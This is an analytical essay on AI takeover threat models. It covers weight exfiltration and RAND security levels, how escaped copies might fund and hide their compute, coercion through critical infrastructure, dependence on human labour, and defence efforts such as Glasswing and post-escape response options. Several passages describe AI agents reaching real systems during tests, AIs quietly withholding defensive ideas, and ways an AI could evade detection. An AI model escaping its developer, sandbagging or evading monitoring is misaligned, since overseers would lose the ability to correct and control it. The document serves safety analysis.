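To escape with its full abilities, an AI would have to get its own weights past its developer's security. Developers take particular care over weights because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring, strip out its safety training, and make more copies. The developer can't disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password.

RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, proposed a scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five security levels describe the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

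1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
3. organised criminal groups and insiders
4. the ordinary operations of the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

A level therefore describes the kind of attacker the defences can withstand, and buying a particular set of security products doesn't guarantee reaching it. Level 3 protection might be adequate for a model that interests only criminals but not for one that a foreign intelligence agency badly wants.

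The scale is harder to apply to a model that tries to steal itself. The model has the skills of an outside attacker and some of an employee's access, and many copies of it may be working inside the company at once. It may also write some of the security software. A rating based on human attackers could also go out of date quickly, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network suggests. But a developer has more power over its own model than over a foreign spy, because it can read much of the model's reasoning, limit its access and test how it responds to bait.

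Anthropic's risk report describes two of the company's own levels of protection for model weights, ASL-2 and ASL-3. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy made autonomous replication one of the abilities that would trigger the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI similarly moved replication from the risks it tracks to those it researches, so the ability no longer delays a release. Both companies loosened these rules while models were getting much better at replicating, though a company may have good reasons to focus on other dangers and can protect its weights well without this trigger.

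### What would an escaped copy live on?

A developer pays for its model's chips and electricity, but an escaped copy would have to earn or steal what it needs to run. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. The largest Qwen model in their study needs two better chips, which together rent for $5–8 an hour.

Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but Barnett's figure of one terabyte for the leading open models gives a rough idea. The better chips hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the weights in their memory would take at least 13 of them:

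1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

At the same prices, 13 chips would cost about $285,000–455,000 a year. An income of $1 million a year would pay for two or three sets of 13, compared with 57 to 114 of the single chips that run the small model. Each set could run multiple agents at once, and compression could reduce the cost. The total would still be far below Karnofsky's 300 million copies, which could use all of the developer's training hardware.

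An AI with good technical skills could plausibly earn this much, and a few software contracts might be enough to start with. But honest work would be difficult, because customers could usually buy a newer model from its developer, and the escaped copy would need bank accounts and a convincing identity. Crime might pay far more but would attract the police. The copy would also have to spend the money on computing power without being caught. Governments could ask cloud companies to check their customers more carefully, but many businesses rent servers of this size, and a few careless or dishonest suppliers would be enough to keep a small population of copies running.

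An escaped frontier model could steal computing power instead of buying it. However, the best chips are expensive and their owners usually keep them busy, so somebody is likely to notice if they are running something else. Neglected machines are safer to steal, but they are usually less powerful, and a frontier model could barely run on them, if at all.

The copy would also become outdated, because its developer would keep training better models on tens of thousands of chips that the copy wouldn't have. Open-weight models are only 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models at hacking, so anybody might soon be able to download a model as skilled as the copy, and defenders would have even newer ones.

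An escaped AI could try to keep up by improving itself, but its small supply of chips would limit how much it could do. It could also switch to a newer open-weight model, as Air and colleagues suggest a capable system might do to reduce the hardware it needs. But the new model would have different training and might not share the old one's aims. Likewise, if an AI spread Qwen's weights around the world, as Opus 4.6 did on a very small scale, the copies might not share that AI's aims.

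These constraints make it look difficult for today's models to gain power slowly and independently from outside their developer's systems. They matter less to an AI that can achieve its aims quickly, or one that already controls its developer's data centre and keeps outside copies only as backups. They would also matter less if people helped the AI. A government or company that had stolen a frontier model might give it all the hardware it could use, although the AI would then depend on its new owner.

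### Could anyone get the copies back?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classifies the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse. Elsewhere, Barnett writes slightly more mildly that if a catastrophically dangerous model able to replicate and adapt got out, shutting it down could prove "extraordinarily difficult". Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

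It is hard to be certain that every copy of a model's weight files has been deleted, even if the model never leaves its developer, because training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. If the weights had reached only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded.

An escaped model needs chips and electricity to run, and Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The owners of those data centres could deny that computing power to the model without finding every hard drive that holds a copy. This would work much better against a model that needs 13 or more high-end chips than against one that fits on a television box. It would also require cooperation between many owners and governments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent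 Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose in an open network, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

The weights can therefore reasonably be described as "nearly impossible to recall", but the copies would not necessarily become powerful. A few might survive for years on badly run servers without getting enough hardware to threaten anyone. A person or another AI might also run a forgotten copy long after everyone had stopped looking, when hardware would be much cheaper, but by then the model would be competing with systems many generations newer.

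## What would control of critical systems give an AI?

Control of critical systems might give a small number of AIs far more power than their hardware alone would. A few escaped copies could not outmatch humanity by numbers, as Karnofsky's 300 million might, but whoever controls a city's water or electricity can hurt millions of people without an army. That extra power would support the argument's fourth premise, that an AI's resources can grow until they outmatch anything people can bring against them.

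An attacker who gets into a critical system might achieve disruption, coercion or lasting control. Disruption means the system stops working for a while. Coercion means people obey the attacker because they fear disruption. Under lasting control, the system keeps working, but for the attacker, and its owners can't take it back.

To take over, an AI would need lasting control over whatever people could use to stop it, though it would not have to run the power grid itself. If it blacked out a country for a week, but engineers then restored the power and turned the AI off, it would not have decided humanity's future. Disruption and coercion could help it take over only if they gave it an advantage that remained after they ended.

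### How long do breakdowns last?

Four well-documented cases give an idea of the scale. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged an Iranian nuclear plant. Western governments blame a group within Russia's military for NotPetya, a program that wiped computers in Ukraine and then around the world. Investigators have linked the same group to the Ukrainian power cut. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident caused by a faulty update from an American security company.

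| Case | What failed | For how long | How people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered in 2010) | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz | Months | Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukrainian power cut (December 2015) | Electricity for about 225,000 customers of three regional companies | One to six hours, though the control systems took months to repair fully | Engineers went to the substations and worked the switches by hand |
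| NotPetya (June 2017) | Computers at thousands of organisations, including ports, hospitals and drug makers | Days to weeks for most, longer for some | Companies rebuilt their systems; the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| CrowdStrike outage (July 2024) | About 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, banks and hospitals | Hours to about ten days | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and staff repaired many of the machines in person |

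Stuxnet did the most physical damage, but Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Estimates of how far the attack set back Iran's nuclear programme range from hardly at all to about two years. NotPetya cost the most, with total damage of more than $10 billion by the White House's estimate.

Recovery often depended on people doing by hand what computers normally did. The attackers in Ukraine tried to slow the repairs, but the engineers still had manual switches and knew how to use them. Other organisations might find this harder. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Some of the rest could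 presumably keep part of their service running, and a hospital or water company would prioritise that part.

Luck also helped Maersk recover. NotPetya wiped almost every copy of the records Maersk's network used to control who could access what. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the attack reached it.

The CrowdStrike outage hit so many organisations at once because they had allowed one company to change their computers automatically. It affected less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, yet Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and told everyone how to fix it, which an attacker would not do.

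These cases are a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because the attackers had limited aims and most of the world was unaffected and could send money, equipment and experts. An AI might attack again during the repairs, or in many places at once. Still, these events fell far short of lasting control, since nobody who caused them ended up running a shipping company or a power grid.

### AI in industrial systems

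Operational technology, or OT, means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Plants differ from one another, and attacking one used to take rare expertise, which discouraged many hackers. Security experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think AI is removing this barrier while also giving defenders new tools.

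In August 2026, the FBI and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for attacks on a widely used family of industrial controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Water, energy, food and manufacturing companies were at risk. People are misusing AI in these cases, so an AI acting for itself might not be the first to test these defences.

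AISI's Cooling Tower is a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's early study of its cyber ranges, the most recent models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed to finish, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The model started with access to the network, which had no defenders.

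AISI had announced no later Cooling Tower result on its blog by late October. In December, it reported that models had solved Zero Energy, which imitates a research company's office network despite its name. Those models would probably do better on Cooling Tower than Mythos Preview did, but that is a guess.

The consultancy Booz Allen has also tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, navigated unfamiliar systems and adapted when blocked. In one case, a model that started at the edge of the network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

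Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested only planning. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them how to achieve a particular aim. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos counted among the frontier models succeeded in only 17.9–31.9%, and the best foreign open-weight model in 36.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell what explains the differences. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they have a reason to publicise frightening results, although the equipment in Booz Allen's test did move.

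A simulation leaves out much of what happens after the intruder gets in. A real plant has operators who may notice something is wrong, mechanical safety devices that work without a computer, and staff who can disconnect the controls. Cooling Tower doesn't test whether a model could keep control of a plant for a month while those people tried to regain it.

Real industrial systems may also be easier to break than simulated ones. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt them, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. This fragility helps an AI that only wants disruption, but an AI that wants lasting control could break the plant while trying to take it over.

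### Why have cyberattacks achieved so little?

Maschmeyer (2021) observed in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* that defence planners had worried about cyber war for three decades and it had not happened. Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, is one of several scholars who think people overestimate what states can achieve by hacking.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke made an influential version of this case in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). Gartzke accepts that cyberattacks can do harm, but asks what the attacker would gain. Damage to computers is usually temporary, so it changes the balance of power only if the attacker uses the time to do something more permanent. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 so that it could conquer territory while the American fleet was out of action. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" with no invasion behind it would anger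 the victim and leave it almost as strong as before. Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks to be most useful to states that already have powerful armed forces.

An AI has no armed forces of its own. On Gartzke's view, it would be in a worse position than a hostile state with the same hacking skills, unless it could seize weapons or get a government to fight for it.

Gartzke also doubts that cyberattacks are good for coercion. A government can parade its tanks and still use them the next day, but an attacker who proves it can get into a power company tells the company where to look for the weakness. If the attacker reveals nothing, the victim may not believe the threat.

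A simple calculation shows what coercion requires. Suppose that an attack would cost the victim D. The probability of attack is p if the victim refuses the demand and q if it gives in. If the demand itself costs C, giving in is worthwhile when

C < (p − q) × D

If a blackout would cost $10 billion, and the attacker will cause it with 80% probability (p) if the victim refuses and 30% probability (q) even if it pays, the victim should pay up to $5 billion. A threat fails if the victim thinks the attacker is bluffing, because p is then low. It also fails if the victim expects an attack whether or not it pays, because q is then about as high as p.

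Criminals regularly succeed at extortion when their demands are small. In May 2021, hackers attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about six days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Paying was an easy decision because a longer closure would have cost far more. But the US government recovered about half of the ransom's value within a month.

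At the other extreme, the AI could demand control of humanity's future. C would then be so large that a rational government would accept great damage rather than agree. The AI would also find it hard to promise credibly that it would stop there, since each concession would make it stronger and its next threat worse. It might do better with a series of modest demands, none of which seemed worth risking a disaster to refuse. But governments would learn from each demand that a hostile AI existed, and they might decide to fight while they still could.

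In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) explains the poor record of cyberattacks differently, arguing that attackers want speed, intensity (how much damage or change they cause) and control over the effects, but that gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the other two. The evidence is a case study of the Russia-Ukraine conflict.

The 2015 power cut and NotPetya fit this pattern well. The 2015 attackers spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks and cut power for a few hours. A second attack a year later cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. NotPetya was much more destructive, but it spread far beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia.

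The trade-off comes from how hacking works. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* explains that an attacker needs time to explore the target and find suitable weaknesses. Spies and saboteurs faced the same problems long before computers. Anyone who secretly uses a system against its owner must first understand it, then avoid discovery, and is limited to what the system can be made to do.

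Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's verdict that cyber operations have "limited utility" ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Few goals could be more important than a takeover, but it might not be urgent for a patient AI.

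### Which of these limits would bind an AI?

Some of the slowness comes from how people organise the work. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, which conducts cyber operations for the American military, is built for patient intelligence gathering and so takes weeks or months over work that could be done in hours. An AI would not have to wait for committee approval, and it could explore hundreds of networks at once without rest. Booz Allen's 16 minutes would be remarkably fast even for a human expert.

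Other delays come from the target. An attacker who wants to know how a power grid behaves on the coldest day of the year may have to wait for winter or trust a simulation. Running a plant may also depend on knowing things that nobody has written down, such as which valve sticks. Intelligence helps an AI guess these things, but a wrong guess about a live plant could cause an obvious accident.

Discovery is as much of a problem for an AI intruder as for a human one, because the owner can then change passwords, disconnect machines and go back to manual work. The models tested so far have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. An AI that was better at hacking might cause disruption before the owner could respond, but if it wanted lasting control, the owner would have unlimited time to notice it.

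The target's design also limits the intensity of an attack, whoever carries it out. A water company's computers can stop the pumps or run them badly, but they can't command soldiers. To get more power from critical systems, an AI would need to control many of them, or a few unusually important ones, and keep them all out of their owners' control at the same time.

The trilemma describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control at a given level of skill, which weakens it as an argument about AI. An AI might outperform human attackers on all three and still have to trade them against one another. Maschmeyer's case study covers only human attackers, so it can't show how much better an attacker could be.

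Restraint may also partly explain why there has been no cyber war in three decades. Governments that could seriously damage a rival's power grid know that the rival could retaliate, with missiles if necessary. An AI with no territory or citizens might have less to fear, so this record is only moderately reassuring. But the AI would still need data centres, and a government that knew which ones it was using could bomb them or cut off their electricity.

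Gartzke's main objection holds up best. Disruption gives an attacker time, but somebody has to use that time to take and hold something. An invading country uses soldiers for this. An AI would need willing people, or machines, to act for it in the physical world, and greater hacking skill doesn't create them.

### Could an AI finish the job?

The most extreme way for an AI to stop people from taking back control would be to kill them all. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether an AI could do this, not whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

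They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change:

- **Nuclear war** would be cataclysmic but probably would not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out.
- **Pandemics** were a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
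- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave places where people could live. The deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not, but an AI would have to organise their production on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

Even very high death rates leave survivors. If a disease killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would remain:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

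Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. All the extinction scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out, and none could happen by accident.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, hide its actions for long enough while persuading people to help it, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development.

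Extinction is a stricter test than takeover, because an AI could control humanity's future while millions of people were still alive, provided they could not challenge it. The nuclear result is therefore less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. If only a few farmers survived, humanity would not be extinct, but they might be unable to do anything about an AI. The AI would then have to maintain itself with whatever was left of the world economy, so the ability to operate without people matters for takeover as well.

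### The dependence problem

An AI runs on infrastructure that people maintain. Data centres use a lot of electricity and need constant cooling. They usually have emergency generators, but often with only enough fuel for a few days. An AI that brought down the power grid would therefore put its own operation at risk.

The AI's hardware would need maintenance too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Problems with the chips caused more than half of these interruptions. An AI can fix many such faults by itself with a restart, but others require a person to replace a part.

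Chips would not all fail at once. If 5% broke permanently each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about 13 and a half years:

0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5

The supply of new chips would be harder to preserve. Factories in Taiwan make most of the most advanced ones, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build, and both rely on specialised suppliers in many other countries. If an AI wrecked the world economy, it could lose the ability to replace its hardware long before its last chip wore out.

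This makes some threats less credible. People might reasonably doubt that an AI that wanted to survive would destroy every power grid. They would have less reason to doubt a threat against a single region, since copies of the AI elsewhere could keep running.

An AI's dependence does not fully protect people, because the AI might misjudge the damage or not care what happened to itself. The result could be a terrible disaster. But an AI that soon stopped working would not control the future, so this would not be a takeover in the sense used here.

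Human helpers are one answer to the dependence problem. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have human allies who own property for them, and in RAND's analysis, the AI has to persuade people to help it. A handful of allies might be enough to rent servers and receive deliveries, but running power stations and chip factories takes hundreds of thousands of people, far too many to keep a conspiracy secret.

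Most of those people might not need to know about the AI, though. A hidden AI could use the electricity that engineers produce for everybody, just as a burglar can drive on public roads. This works only while the AI stays hidden or appears harmless. If it openly tried to rule, the engineers could stop work or cut off its power, so it would have to pay them, frighten them or convince them that they were better off under its rule.

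The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that control is what matters. Once an AI has control, people would probably never regain it, and the AI could make them carry out its plans. Historical genocides show that a regime in control of a population can kill much of it even with simple technology. This is a fair criticism of RAND's focus on whether an AI could reach every survivor. But the argument doesn't explain how an AI would get control, and the regimes in those examples had many willing people to enforce their orders.

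Robots could replace the helpers. In the Sable story, machines take over the work of people killed by the plague, and in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI turns on humanity only after robots can run the economy. These robots would have to not only assemble cars but also mine metals, repair power lines, and manufacture chips and more robots. An AI could hardly build such an economy in secret, so it would have to rely on the economic-dependence route, in which people make the robots because they are useful and then let them replace human workers.

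An AI might instead seize robots that other companies had built and sold. It would need no customers of its own, but the rest of the economy would have to automate first. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people losing their economic importance would then also apply to the capability route. The dependence problem protects people less as power stations and factories need fewer human workers.

Finally, an AI in permanent control would not have to manage without people immediately. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could let people maintain the grid for decades while it developed replacements. Waiting is much less useful to an AI that has not yet taken control, because people may catch it or a newer model may overtake it. If it is waiting for people to automate their power stations, it also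 needs them to keep buying AI, though not necessarily copies of itself.

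## Could defenders stop it in time?

The argument's fifth premise is that an AI trying to take over could break into networks, gather resources and find helpers before people stopped it. But people can also use AI to defend themselves. A model that can break into a network can also help the network's owner find its weaknesses, and other models might help people resist diseases or propaganda.

### The case for defence

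*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), by a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a detailed case for this kind of optimism. It criticises the "race" ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

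Buterin sets aside whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default and how soon it will arrive, and asks only how easily it could win. For airborne diseases, Buterin guesses that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by half as much again. If these effects multiply, the total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough to stop it spreading. A tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, would slow measles but not stop it. These are rough guesses about existing diseases, and an engineered one might behave differently.

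Buterin acknowledges that he is more hopeful about computer security than most experts. He argues that attackers would find plenty of flaws if only they had a superhuman tool for finding them, but that if everyone had one, software makers could run it on each program before release and leave attackers little to find. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which is weak support because an AI model compiled the figures. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that he has since argued for using AI in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

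Buterin wants to protect people from persuasion by giving them AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A superhumanly persuasive AI would then face people whose advisers are almost as capable as it is. Politicians, civil servants and programmers would need these advisers most urgently, because they make many of the important decisions.

Even imperfect, these defences might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would be risking that position on an attack that would probably fail in part. They would be less likely to deter an AI that expected its developer to retrain or replace it soon, since it would have less to lose.

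### Who would control the strongest models?

The best defensive AIs might share the attacker's aims. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that nobody in the "race" ending learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so people could not have the loyal AI advisers that Buterin recommends. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Abram Demski added that all the best AIs in that scenario belong to one coalition, and people would depend on them for new defences. If a defence stood in the coalition's way, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. More AI companies might not help, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

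Doing poor work might give the AIs away, though. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with its AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, the company could investigate and train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would agree on what a missing idea meant. An AI could run impressive projects while neglecting the ones that would work, and this might look like ordinary bad judgement. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected only a few junior employees to distrust it.

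Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. It's a fair question to put to anyone who assumes that defences will appear as soon as they are technically possible.

Another objection is that securing networks does not protect a country from an army. France might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker and still lose a war against robot forces built in the United States and China.

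The two sides make different assumptions. Buterin assumes that several groups have AI close to the best, that some of it works for people, and that no single AI controls all the police forces or sources of information. He agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo assumes that the strongest AIs are all misaligned, that their developer and the government trust them, and that any loyal AI is too far behind. He thinks a six-month gap would probably be too large. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years it would take to build robots and factories.

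AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed models in hacking, which is within the disputed range. Rival closed models may be less far behind. But if AI research keeps accelerating, a gap of the same length will mean a bigger difference in ability.

The army is less of a problem in the capability route. In *AI 2027*, people build the robot forces and trust AI to run them, which is a case of economic dependence. An AI that had never left its developer would have no army unless it could seize one, and governments would still have theirs. Buterin's concession about computer security is more worrying here. A misaligned model that its developer kept private might be the attacker Buterin describes, able to find flaws with a tool nobody else has.

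### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave about 50 partners access so that they could search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic reported that the partners had found a total of more than ten thousand serious flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations.

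Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
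| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them:

629 ÷ 5,087 ≈ 12%

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. They confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws maintainers may never fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it still doesn't have enough people to check what its models find.

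Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and said Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the lower count, 217, is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may partly explain its harsh tone.

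Outsiders can't easily judge the partners' work. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Withholding the details protects people who still use the faulty software. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

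By either count, AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Finding a flaw doesn't weaken the software, but another AI may find the same flaw before it is fixed.

Glasswing also gives defenders no head start over the model doing the searching, because a misaligned model would find each flaw before its developer learned of it and might not report them all. This is Demski's worry on a smaller scale. Checking the same software with another company's model would help, unless that model missed the same flaws or had similar aims.

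### Hours or months?

A fix protects a computer only once the owner installs it. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of the real harm from hacking to publicly known flaws that owners have patched on only some devices. The ratings agency Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. After two models solved Zero Energy in December, the NCSC advised organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies.

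Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. An owner who takes 90 days to install the fix is exposed for 60 days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 89 days. An owner who installs the fix within six hours is safe from this attack in both cases. Fast patching can offset much of the attackers' gain in speed, although it does nothing against a zero-day.

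Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer provides fixes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the agency's Ollie Whitehouse said that organisations would need to replace such equipment or bring it back into support. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. Following this advice could be expensive for a water company whose pumps are meant to last for decades.

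The NCSC still thinks the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders own the systems, so they can change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But the agency warns that they will have to invest to use this advantage. Repairs appear to be speeding up. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

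But attackers can use AI more freely. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can try again when it fails. A defending agent often gets no clear signal of whether it has made a system safer, and a bad repair might shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each action.

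Chismon's point about failure applies better to criminals than to an AI trying to take over, because one failed attack could reveal that the AI was hostile. His other points apply to both. The UK is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. The agents could respond faster if people let them act without approval, but this would make the country more dependent on AI.

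### Who noticed in 2026?

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice an AI intruder.

| Agents | Who noticed | By design or by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | By design, though it could not tell whose agents they were |
| OpenAI's, on its own computing cluster | OpenAI | By design; the alarm also led staff to the Hugging Face attack |
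| OpenAI's, on a German wiki | The wiki's moderator | By chance, while looking after the site |
| Anthropic's, in its hacking tests | Anthropic, up to seven months later | Through searches that began after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI's, in its hacking test | AISI, after three days | Partly by design, through a general security alert |

Martin reports that Google's models also reached real systems during security tests.

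Ordinary security caught some of these agents without specific preparation, which is encouraging. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did if OpenAI had kept quiet. The list also leaves out any undiscovered intrusions. An AI that needed to keep control of thousands of computers for months would probably have been noticed somewhere, but one that could finish in a night might not have been noticed in time. Even Hugging Face took days to remove the agents.

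### What could people do after an escape?

Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher proposes a framework that combines response (containing the AI and neutralising the threat) with resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the damage does not become catastrophic).

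Governments might not know who or what was attacking them. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading, for unknown reasons. *Infinite Potential* identifies correct attribution as a key need, because international responses would depend on it. A government that mistakenly blamed a rival state might start a war while the agents continued their attack.

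*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options that a government could in principle use quickly, and without other countries' agreement, against an AI that had spread around the world. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that none was reliable and all risked catastrophic collateral damage. The table lists some of the likely drawbacks.

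| Option | What it might cost | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Power grids and electronics that people need, and possibly a nuclear war | Doubtful, because some of the AI's machines might survive |
| A global internet shutdown | Payments, supply chains and much of the world's communication | It might stop copies from spreading, but they could keep running |
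| A specialised "tool AI" that fights the rogue one | Damage to the computers they fought over, and the risk of losing control of the tool too | Only if the tool was skilled enough and stayed loyal |

The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. If an internet shutdown reduced this by a tenth, the cost would be about $27 billion a day:

$100 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 365 ≈ $27 billion

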